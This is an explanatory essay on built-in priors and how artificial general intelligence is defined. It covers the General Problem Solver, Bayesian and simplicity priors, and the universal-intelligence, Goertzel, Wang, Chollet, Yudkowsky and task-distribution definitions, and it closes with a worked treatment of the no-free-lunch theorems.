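# Can general problem solving be defined without prior knowledge? Built-in priors and artificial general intelligence

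## What is a prior, and what would solving problems without one mean?

General problem solving is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that neither the solver nor its makers anticipated. Many descriptions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, rely on this idea. People bring a lot of knowledge to a new problem, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight, or that a pattern that has held ten times will probably hold again. AI researchers and philosophers of induction have long asked how much of this knowledge a solver could do without, and whether general problem solving can even be defined without reference to such knowledge.

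### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon produced the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) gives its overall plan. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version routine by routine, so readers can see exactly which parts were general and which were not.

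GPS used means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. One of Newell's test problems was to turn the logical expression "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The program compares the two and finds that R is on the wrong side. It looks up differences of position in a table, finds a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and", and applies it. A second comparison finds "implies" where the target has "or", and the table lists a rule for that too. Swapping P and Q then produces the target. If a rule does not fit the current expression, GPS sets a new goal of changing the expression so that the rule fits, and works on that goal in the same way, so a long problem breaks down into a tree of short ones.

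This procedure contains nothing specific to logic. The core of the program, about 4,700 words of computer memory, dealt only with abstract "objects", which can differ, and "operators", which can change them. A programmer wrote everything about a particular subject by hand, in a separate block that Newell called a task environment. The block for logic took about 2,100 words, nearly half as much as the core. It held the rules of inference, the kinds of difference two expressions can have, a ranking of those differences by difficulty or importance, and the "table of connections", which paired each difference with the rules worth trying.

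The other finished block, about 900 words long, was for a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The programmer again supplied the possible boatloads, the test for a forbidden position, and the table.

Adding a third subject to GPS would have taken considerable work, as Newell showed using the case of trigonometric identities. Whoever added a subject needed "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". One operator, which simplified expressions by rules such as "x plus x equals 2x", had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of the program. Newell set aside sums with an indefinite number of terms because they did not fit the form in which GPS stored its rules. A programmer could treat the minus sign as joining two terms or as attaching to one, and the choice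 determined which of the existing logic routines would still be useful. Newell remarked that basic decisions about representation "can affect everything else". Trigonometry was the easy case, which he had picked because it resembles logic, and he thought chess would be much harder to fit to the program. Ernst and Newell (1967) later devoted a conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, to such problems.

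A teaching note from the University of Texas at Austin describes GPS as an attempt at a mechanism for new areas, "given domain-specific knowledge about that area". That is a fair description. GPS was general in that it applied one procedure to several subjects, but it could not handle a subject until someone had supplied knowledge about it.

### Three meanings of "without domain knowledge"

Domain knowledge is information about a particular class of problems that someone supplies to a system instead of the system learning it for itself. The hand-written parts of GPS suggest that the term covers at least three kinds of information, and a solver could lack one of them while having plenty of the others.

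The most obvious kind of prior is facts. GPS's programmer gave it the rules of logic and the capacity of the boat. A different program could start without these facts and discover them, for example by putting three people in the boat and observing that it sinks. When people say that a system began "from scratch", they usually mean that it lacked such facts, and there is no paradox in a system like that.

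But the sinking of the boat is one event. To use it, the program has to conclude that three people will also sink the boat if they try tomorrow, or from the other side of the river, or if all three are cannibals. Its observations do not settle this, because they fit equally well with the hypothesis that boats sink only on the first attempt. A program that learns therefore needs some preference among hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far. GPS did not learn from data in this way, so it had no preferences among hypotheses, but it had similar preferences among moves. The ranking of differences and the order of rules in the table of connections both determined where it looked first. Some of this guidance was optional, since Newell noted that GPS would run perfectly well without the filter that screened out unpromising operators. A preference about where to search can therefore just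 save effort, whereas a learning program cannot do without a preference among hypotheses.

The last of the three is the framing of the problem, which covers what the solver can perceive, what it can do, and what counts as success. People who played the river puzzle with physical pieces could often recall only the starting position, the present one and the one just before it. GPS normally kept every position it had reached. To imitate the human players, Newell wrote a special top-level routine that made the program move only from the latest position on the "board". The puzzle's rules and goal were the same, but the solver faced a different task because Newell had changed what it could look back at.

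It is hard to see how a solver could be entirely free of framing. Replacing a list of boatloads with a camera and motors removes many of the designer's assumptions, but somebody still chose the camera, the motors and the goal. Theorists call the system that chooses actions the **agent**, and everything that returns observations and rewards to it the **environment**. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. In the river puzzle, the agent picks a boatload, the environment returns the new position of the six travellers, and a reward might arrive when all of them are across. The two terms are extremely general, but they are still a framing, because using them assumes that there is a boundary between solver and world and that success comes as a number.

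A system said to work "without prior knowledge" often has no built-in facts but still has the other two kinds of prior. Most of the theoretical dispute is about preferences among hypotheses, which can be analyzed exactly.

### A prior at work on six digits

A **prior** is the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. The weights are probabilities and add up to 1. When data arrive, the learner revises them by Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability:

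P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior weight of the hypothesis, and P(D given H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the total probability of the data, the sum of P(D given H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses being considered. A hypothesis gains weight to the extent that the data are more probable under it than under its rivals.

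Suppose a learner sees the digits 010101 and considers two hypotheses. Under "alternation", the sequence starts with 0 and alternates forever, so these six digits have probability 1. Under "fair coin", each digit is independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so these six digits have probability (1/2)^6, or 1/64.

If the learner started with equal weights of 1/2, the revised weight of alternation is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/128), which is 64/65, or about 0.985. The learner is nearly sure the next digit is 0.

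A second learner might start out thinking alternation very unlikely, giving it a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million, and the rest to the fair coin. The same six digits again multiply the odds by 64, but this raises the weight of alternation to only about 0.00006, so this learner still regards the next digit as a toss-up. Both learners used all the data and did the arithmetic correctly, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of them started with the right weights.

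With enough evidence, the difference between these two learners stops mattering much. Every further digit that keeps to the pattern doubles the odds on alternation, so after twenty more digits the sceptic is as confident as the first learner was after six. But this works only because the sceptic gave alternation some weight to begin with. If the initial weight is zero, Bayes' rule multiplies zero at every step, and no amount of data will raise it.

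Under a prior that gives every sequence the same weight, which looks like the most open-minded choice, earlier digits don't change the prediction for the next one. There are 128 sequences of seven binary digits, so each has a weight of 1/128. Seeing 010101 rules out all but 0101010 and 0101011, which still have equal weights, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 1/2. However long the alternation goes on, half of the remaining sequences continue with 0 and half with 1.

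| Prior | Probability that the next digit is 0, after 6 alternating digits | After 26 alternating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation 1/2, fair coin 1/2 | 0.992 | more than 0.9999999 |
| Alternation 2^-20, fair coin the rest | 0.50003 | 0.992 |
| Every sequence equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner with the prior in the last row can store the digits it has seen, but they never change what it expects next. The prior is not really neutral, because giving every sequence the same weight is mathematically the same as being certain that the digits come from a fair coin. That is a strong assumption about the world, and it is false for most sequences that anyone cares about.

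A learner could instead assume that the digits come from a coin of unknown bias and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 000000, it would give a probability of 7/8 to another 0, by a formula that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. But after 010101 it would give 1/2, and it would still give 1/2 after a million alternating digits, because it counts the zeros and ignores their order. It can therefore learn frequencies and nothing else, whereas a learner that gives equal weight to every sequence can't learn at all. So nobody can follow the instruction to "treat everything equally" until they have decided what the things are.

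Many learning systems have no explicit list of hypotheses and no stated weights, but their design can play the same role as a prior. For example, a program that predicts whichever digit has most often followed the latest one learns 010101 almost at once. It fails on 00110011, because a 0 comes after a 0 about as often as a 1 does. A program that looks at the latest two digits handles this sequence easily but will fail on some longer pattern. The programmer's choice of how many digits the program looks at acts as a prior. The broader term is **inductive bias**, which means anything in a learner, explicit or not, that makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. A prior is one form of it. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any would have no grounds for predictions about cases it had not seen.

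### Preferring what is simple

If a learner must prefer some hypotheses to others, the obvious choice is to prefer simple ones. Alternation seems a better bet than "alternates for the first six digits and then stops" because it is simpler. Stating this preference mathematically requires a measure of simplicity, usually the length of a computer program.

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of a million alternating binary digits has a low complexity because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. A million digits from a fair coin almost always have a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than the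 sequence.

Program length depends on the computer or, equivalently, on the programming language. The definition therefore needs a **reference machine**, the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) used to measure program length. A common scheme gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^-L, where L is the length of its shortest program in binary digits, so each extra digit halves the weight. The Solomonoff prior extends this idea to every hypothesis that a computer can express.

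The sceptical learner's weight of 2^-20 could come from a machine on which the shortest program for alternation is 20 digits long. If the machine's designer had made alternation a built-in instruction, with a program one digit long, the weight would be 1/2, the confident learner's starting weight. Two learners could therefore follow the same rule, "prefer the simpler hypothesis", see the same six digits, and give alternation probabilities of 0.00006 and 0.985. People disagree about how much this matters, since enough data will bring the two probabilities together. Even so, the choice of machine determines the prior, so appealing to simplicity does not by itself remove the need to choose a prior.

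One question is whether anybody can define generality without preferences of this kind. The prior that treated every sequence alike suggests that this is difficult, and the no-free-lunch theorems prove a related result for learning and search as a whole. But a definition of general intelligence is not a learner, so these results might not apply to it. The other question is what follows from the choice of preferences. If every solver that learns has to favour some worlds over others, it matters a good deal which worlds it favours, who picks them, and what happens to the solver in a world it considered a one-in-a-million possibility.

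## How is general intelligence defined, and what does each definition assume?

A definition of general intelligence may require a preference among problems, even though it makes no predictions and so doesn't require a preference among hypotheses, as a learner does. Most machines do well on some problems and badly on others, so anyone who wants to call one machine more generally capable than another has to combine these results somehow. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining them, and some have tried to remove the need to.

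No fact would show one of these definitions to be true and the rest false. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday idea with an exact one, the replacement can only be more or less satisfactory. He judged replacements by their similarity to the everyday idea, exactness, usefulness in research and simplicity. His example was "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the word's meaning, making the category less similar to the everyday idea but much more useful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applied Carnap's standards to six kinds of definition of intelligence and favoured one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. That definition still requires someone to decide which futures the predictions are about and what counts as a benefit.

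### Reward averaged over every computable environment

The most exact definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal sentence that they had distilled from many earlier definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics. They called the result **universal intelligence**:

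Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

The agent, π, is defined as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't limit what follows the rule, which could be a program or a person pressing keys.

An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything so far, including the agent's own actions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The environment then shows the coins and pays a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best agent always guesses 1. An agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

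V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Theorists often shrink later rewards by a fixed factor to keep such totals finite, but the factor also determines how far ahead the agent should plan. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a planning horizon, since looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

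E is the set of all environments that meet this condition and are computable, meaning that a program can calculate their probabilities. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple environments, just as the 2^-L scheme gives more weight to simple hypotheses.

The environments need unequal weights because E is infinite, and equal weights over infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter therefore write that "we must weight some environments higher than others." They favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence itself. If an intelligence test shows the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and then gives 58.

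Legg and Hutter apply this preference even when it gets the agent killed. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve rounds, "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. In the thirteenth, the questioner shoots anyone who answers "yes". They hold that "yes" is still the most intelligent answer in that round, and that a dim player who misses the pattern and says "no" survives by luck. They want to measure whether an agent acts in the way most likely to succeed given what it knows, which in their view depends on good prior assumptions.

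This is their definition's main assumption about the world. An agent gets a high Υ by expecting simple patterns to continue, whether or not they do in the environment where it is used. If patterns usually broke off at moments that no simple rule could predict, Υ would be a poor measure of how well agents would do. The definition also assumes that success can be measured by a single number and that the environment is computable. Legg and Hutter defend computability by pointing out that there is no evidence of anything in physics that a computer could not simulate in the relevant sense. They concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

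The rankings also depend heavily on the weights. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it. That ranking fits most people's idea of generality, but only because chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter were not sure how well people would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They thought a person might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. Nobody can check this, because K is not computable, and they offer Υ as a definition, not a test.

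### Reversing a ranking by changing the weights

A small example shows how much can depend on the weights alone. A machine has two buttons, left and right. In each of ten rounds, exactly one button is correct, and pressing it scores 0.1, so a perfect score is 1. In the "steady" environment, the left button is always correct. In the "alternating" environment, the correct button goes left, right, left, right, and so on. In the "pairs" environment, it goes left, left, right, right, and so on.

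One agent, the Stayer, presses the same button again after a win and changes buttons after a loss. Another, the Switcher, does the opposite. Both start with the left button. In the alternating environment, the Switcher wins every round, while the Stayer wins only the first because it always presses the button that won the previous round. In the steady environment, the Switcher moves to the right button after its first win and stays there, losing every later round.

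| Environment | Stayer's score | Switcher's score | Weights favouring "steady" | Weights favouring "alternating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Alternating | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Pairs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Stayer's weighted total** | | | **0.675** | **0.45** |
| **Switcher's weighted total** | | | **0.425** | **0.65** |

The ranking flips between the two weightings even though the agents and their scores stay the same. Both sets of weights could come from program lengths of one, two and two bits. The only difference would be whether the reference machine's one-bit program encoded the steady or the alternating environment.

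Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how many kinds of alternation the person listing the environments includes. With three environments, the Stayer leads by 0.57 to 0.53. If somebody adds a fourth, in which the rewarded button alternates starting from the right, the Stayer scores 0 there and the Switcher scores 0.9. The Switcher then leads by 0.625 to 0.425.

If one agent scores at least as well as another in every environment, no weighting can rank it lower. Legg and Hutter use a similar argument to rank simple learners. An agent that considers the last two rounds can exploit every regularity available to an agent that considers only the last one, so they rank it higher "in general". The qualification is necessary because an agent with a longer memory has a bigger table to fill and may be slower to learn the steady game. Ranking even these simple learners may therefore need weights.

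Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who established AGI as a field, made the weights an explicit part of the definition. What he called "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals in environments, relative to chosen priors over both, as Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, explained. In a notation like that of universal intelligence, it is

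Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the weight on an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight on a goal within that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there. Legg and Hutter's measure is roughly the case in which ν is 2^(−K(μ)) and the environment's rewards fix the goal. Goertzel also gave an "efficient" version, which accounts for how much computation the agent uses.

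Under this definition, the Stayer and the Switcher present no paradox, because each is more intelligent relative to a different set of weights. A score reported without the weights is therefore incomplete. However, a chess program could score highest if the weights were concentrated on chess, so Goertzel added a separate measure of how general a system is.

Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, also proposed weights relevant to minds like ours, an "embodied communication prior" for agents that have bodies and live among others they communicate with. He wanted to avoid a definition too mathematical to fit any real mind or too human to fit any but ours. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, made the related claim that any general intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures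 that match the world it came from. If they are right, weights over all computable environments are wrong for judging any system that somebody could build.

### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines a system's intelligence as its ability to adapt to its surroundings "with insufficient knowledge and resources," rather than as a sum of scores.

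A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no reliable procedure for a problem, and insufficient resources when it has a procedure but not enough time to run it. Under the working conditions Wang describes, the system has limited speed and memory, tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and they can be about anything, as long as they come in a form the system can take in. A system that already has a complete method for every problem it will face does not need intelligence. Wang compares such a system to an animal acting on instinct, and he thinks it will often do the job better than an intelligent system would.

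Wang also gives "adaptation" an unusual meaning, writing that it "refers to the attempt, not the consequence." For Wang, a system adapts if it uses its past experience to adjust what it does, even if the future turns out to be unlike the past and the adjustment makes things worse. The player who says "yes" in the thirteenth round would meet this standard too.

Because Wang judges the attempt, he needs no list of environments and no weights. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about resources. They considered any mention of limited resources in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. That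 is essentially what AIXI does, Hutter's idealised and uncomputable agent, which by definition has the highest possible Υ. Legg and Hutter can reply that efficiency is a separate virtue, but the agent their definition ranks highest is still one that nobody could ever run.

Wang's other complaint is weaker. He says that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, everything the environment returns may depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, an agent can burn down a house and find it gone the next day. Only the rule that determines how the environment responds is fixed, and that rule can allow a great deal of change.

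Wang's definition still contains assumptions, though less obvious ones. He expects intelligence to be worth having only in a "changing but relatively stable environment", because instinct takes fewer resources in a static world and nothing helps in a completely unpredictable one. This is an assumption about where intelligence is useful. A system could meet his definition in a chaotic world and still achieve nothing.

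Learning from experience also requires an inductive bias, which is another assumption. Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), learns most of its facts and skills, but he built in its grammar, its rules of inference and the routines that select what it processes next. His definition does not specify which rules a system should have.

Wang may also need the weights again when he compares systems. He says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. If one system adapts faster to new languages and another to new machinery, somebody would have to decide how much each kind of adaptation counts before calling either system more intelligent overall.

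### Problems that the developer did not foresee

None of these definitions quite captures the idea of solving problems that nobody anticipated. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet tried to capture it by distinguishing situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. He called the ability to handle the second kind **developer-aware generalisation**.

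When the General Problem Solver (GPS) solved the river-crossing puzzle, the program had never seen the puzzle before, but a programmer who had seen it had written in the knowledge needed to solve it. The programmer had therefore done some of the problem-solving before the program ran. A developer can also increase a system's skill by training it on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new. In either case, a high score is little evidence of how the system would handle a problem outside its developer's experience.

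Chollet's remedy was to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, and to charge it for what it started with. His full formula averages over tasks and over the possible courses of training for each task. Its core is a ratio:

weight of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training does not already reveal. Priors are the share that the system contained at the start, and experience is the amount of relevant information it took in while learning. The ratio is difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, each with experience of 0.3. A system with priors of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is more than twice the ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a system with priors of 0.6.

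Chollet's formula measures prior knowledge and, in effect, subtracts it from the credit a system gets, rather than trying to remove it. This makes his definition more useful than most for comparing a person with a machine. In the same paper he introduced the ARC puzzles, built around this idea. But an assumption about the world remains in the choice of tasks and in the weight on each one, which Chollet left to the judgement of whoever applies the measure. He thought intelligence made sense only relative to some scope of tasks, and he chose a human scope for comparisons with people.

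"Never met before" is also inexact. Every situation differs from earlier ones in some respect, if only its date, and resembles an earlier one in another. A chess position that has never occurred before is still part of a familiar game. To decide whether a developer had anticipated it, someone has to specify which similarities count. Chollet's formula addresses this by measuring how much shorter the solution becomes once the system's starting knowledge and training are available. This is a good answer in principle, but it relies on program length, which requires a reference machine.

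### More widely applicable than a chimpanzee's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, defines general intelligence by comparison and does not claim that it is universal. His page *Artificial General Intelligence*, last updated in 2017, defines an AGI as a machine with some form of the "significantly more generally applicable" intelligence that separates people from chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People have also learned algebra and driving, which resemble nothing their ancestors evolved to do. An AGI would likewise learn many domains, including some it "had no inkling" of when it was switched on.

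Yudkowsky says that people are not perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though he considers calculus objectively much easier. The existence of problems that no one can solve therefore doesn't refute his definition. Even if no person or machine ever recovers a long random password from a well-made scrambled version of it, people can still learn far more subjects than chimpanzees can.

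The definition assumes that domains can be roughly counted, and that it makes sense to say people have mastered more of them than chimpanzees have. The gap between people and chimpanzees is so large that almost any reasonable list of learned skills gives the same answer, although someone could reverse it by putting nearly all the weight on travelling through treetops. The comparison would be much less secure between two machines if one was better at mathematics and the other at managing people. The list of domains would then matter as much as the weights did for the Stayer and the Switcher.

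The definition also assumes that smithing, navigation and algebra have something in common that a brain can exploit, since otherwise a single capacity could not make people better than chimpanzees at all three. Such a common structure is plausible for the things people do, but no theorem guarantees it for every possible problem.

### Is every definition relative to a choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every notion of AGI requires a **task distribution**, the set of problems on which people judge a system and the weight each problem carries. If he is right, the claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the task distribution.

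Majumdar begins with the popular idea that an AGI could solve any problem. If "any problem" has no restrictions, it includes unsolvable problems such as the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. More data and faster computers would not help, so a universal problem solver in this sense is impossible. If somebody instead restricts the class of problems until one system can solve them all, Majumdar thinks the definition's content comes entirely from the restriction, and the "universal problem solver" is just a system that is competent in a chosen domain.

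The argument about unrestricted problems is correct, but the other half of the dilemma goes too far, because a definition can include a restriction without the rest of it being empty. Legg and Hutter consider only computable environments. This excludes any environment that would immediately and correctly mark answers to every halting question, because it would have to solve the halting problem. The remaining class is still very broad. Legg and Hutter also score how well an agent does rather than requiring it to succeed everywhere. The dilemma does show that they had to make a choice, which they acknowledge.

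Majumdar's formal argument concerns definitions based on average performance. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. To show that the distribution matters, he puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. With a pass mark of 0.5, the Stayer passes when all the weight is on the steady environment and fails when it is all on the alternating one. The argument is simple and convincing for breadth of competence, but less convincing for his full definition of AGI, which has nine conditions, including gains from earlier training and from the use of tools. He doesn't show that an agent which does well on one task also meets those conditions there.

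He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop an agent from counting as an AGI, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an AGI may fail on 5% of tasks, moving slightly more than 5% of the distribution's weight onto a task it fails disqualifies it. A smaller shift disqualifies only an agent that was already close to the limit.

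An agent can also be judged without a distribution, by its worst result on any task in the family. An agent that scores at least 0.5 on every task also averages at least 0.5 under every possible weighting. Majumdar acknowledges that this standard is well defined but rejects it because a single adversarial task can drag down any agent's score. The button example supports his objection. The Stayer and the Switcher each have a worst score of 0.1, while an agent that presses buttons at random has an expected score of 0.5 in all three environments. The random agent therefore beats them both by this standard, although it learns nothing. The standard also still requires someone to specify which tasks belong to the family.

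Majumdar does not discuss Wang, and his arguments mostly do not apply to Wang's definition, because his theorems are about performance, which Wang deliberately left out. A system can meet Wang's definition without solving any particular class of problems, so the halting problem does not undermine the definition. Changing how much each task counts also does not affect whether the system tried to use its experience. Majumdar's point about performance matters for Wang only if he wants to say how intelligent a system is, or to claim that an intelligent system will be good at solving problems.

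The dilemma does not apply to Yudkowsky's definition, because he never says that an AGI can solve everything. The relativity argument does apply, since "more widely applicable" is a claim about performance across domains, but how much it matters depends on the size of the gap between the minds being compared. People can weight the domains quite differently and still agree that a person's intelligence is more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's. Majumdar's conclusion that AGI claims are "undefined" without an explicit distribution seems too strong, because a claim can be vague about the weights and still be true under every weighting that anyone would seriously propose.

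The definitions differ mainly in what they measure and in how openly they state their assumptions:

| Definition | What it measures | Where its assumptions sit |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Expected reward over all computable environments | In the weights that favour simple environments, the reference machine, and the use of a single number for success |
| Goertzel: pragmatic general intelligence | Achievement of goals, relative to stated priors | In the weights on environments and goals, which the user must supply |
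| Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Whether a system uses experience to cope with tasks that it has no complete method for | In the rules for learning from experience, and in the expectation that the world is fairly stable |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Skill gained on hard-to-generalise tasks, relative to priors and experience | In the scope and weights of the tasks, and in the measure of what counts as new |
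| Yudkowsky: more generally applicable than chimpanzee intelligence | Breadth of the domains that a mind can learn | In the rough list of domains, and in the claim that they have something in common |
| Majumdar: AGI relative to a task distribution | Whether an agent meets nine conditions within a budget | In the task family, the distribution, the scoring and the budget, all of which the user must state |

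## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general problem solver?

Any definition of general intelligence that averages performance across problems must give each problem a weight. Weighting every possible problem equally seems the most even-handed choice. The **no-free-lunch theorems** show that, under equal weights, all search methods perform equally well on average, and so do all learning methods. Several AI researchers have concluded from this that a general problem solver is impossible. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but researchers disagree about whether an average over every possible problem is relevant to the problems a general solver would meet.

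### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version. A searcher looks for a point with a good value in a finite set of points, X. For example, the points could be delivery routes and the values their lengths. The values come from a finite set, Y. A problem is a function f that gives every point a value, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems, where |X| is the number of points and |Y| is the number of possible values. The searcher does not know f, so it evaluates one point at a time and uses the values it has seen to choose the next point.

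Let d be the list of values that a searcher has seen after m evaluations. The theorem says that for any two search methods, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d given f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d given f, m, a₂), summed over all functions f

Across the whole set of problems, a given list of values turns up equally often whichever method the searcher uses. Any score that depends only on the list, such as its best value, therefore has the same average for every method. When the aim is to find a high value, a method that always moves towards higher neighbours does no better on average than one that always moves towards lower ones.

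The theorem assumes that every function has the same weight. It counts only evaluations of new points, because a method that revisits points wastes evaluations and can do worse than the others. The score depends only on the function values found, so running time is irrelevant. A method can learn about f only by evaluating points, which excludes methods that use the cost of a partial solution to rule out ways of completing it. The theorem does cover methods that choose points at random.

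### A proof with eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A searcher may evaluate two of the points and succeeds if either has the value 1.

Wherever the searcher looks first, four of the eight functions have a 0 there and four have a 1. Whichever value it sees, four functions remain, and at each of the other two points, two of them have a 0 and two have a 1. So the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 each come from exactly two functions, even if the searcher chooses its second point based on the first value. The best value is 1 for every list except 00, so it averages 6/8, or 3/4, for every method. The proof for larger cases repeats this step. After m evaluations, every possible list of m values is compatible with the same number of functions, and the values seen so far give no information about the values at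 other points.

The next table compares two searchers. One evaluates the first and second points, and the other evaluates the third and first. The three digits in each row are the values at the three points, in order.

| Function | Best value at points 1 and 2 | Best value at points 3 and 1 | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | yes |
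| 010 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | no |
| **Average over all eight** | **3/4** | **3/4** | |

If the searchers face only the four non-decreasing functions, whose values never fall from left to right, the searcher that starts at the third point averages 3/4 after one evaluation. The searcher that starts at the first point averages 1/4, and only 1/2 after also evaluating the second point. The advantage of starting on the right disappears over all eight functions because the other four exactly offset it. On those four, after two evaluations, the searcher that starts on the left averages 1 and the one that starts on the right averages 3/4.

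Some restrictions give no method an advantage over another. If the searchers know that exactly one point has the value 1, three functions remain, and every method finds the 1 within two evaluations in two cases out of three. Knowing that 1s are common doesn't favor any method either. If each point independently has a 9/10 chance of being a 1, every method succeeds 99% of the time. Wolpert and Macready describe both kinds of case in general terms. Equal weights therefore guarantee a tie but are not necessary for one, and a searcher gains an advantage only from knowledge that makes some places better to look than others.

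Two methods with the same average performance can also carry different risks. One might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many, which could matter a great deal to someone who wants to avoid disasters.

### Agents in worlds that never repeat

It's not obvious that the theorem carries over from search problems to agents, because an agent's actions can change everything that happens next, while evaluating one point in a search problem does not change the values of the others. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents.

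Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of states and a table that gives, for every state and action, the next state, an observation and a reward. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and required that no machine be in the same state twice. His Proposition 2 states that every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which equals the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a person, a chess computer and a device that presses buttons at random all score 1/2.

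The proof pairs environments that differ in one reward. For example, each environment that gives a reward of 0 for pressing the left button in state 5 has exactly one counterpart that gives 1 and is otherwise identical. An agent has the same experiences in both until it reaches state 5, so it is equally likely to arrive there and press the left button in either. Across all such pairs, for all states and actions, rewards of 0 and 1 occur equally often at every step, so the agent's expected reward at each step is 1/2, whatever it does.

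This argument holds only if states never repeat. If a machine could return to state 5, an agent that had earned a 1 there by pressing the left button could press it again, while an agent in the paired machine would have seen a 0 and might press the right button instead.

The ban still allows regular worlds. The button game in which the left button always wins can be a machine with a separate state for each round, where every state happens to reward "left". But this machine has no more weight than a machine of the same size whose rewards follow no pattern, and there are far more machines without a pattern, so an agent that has won nine times with the left button has learned nothing about the tenth round.

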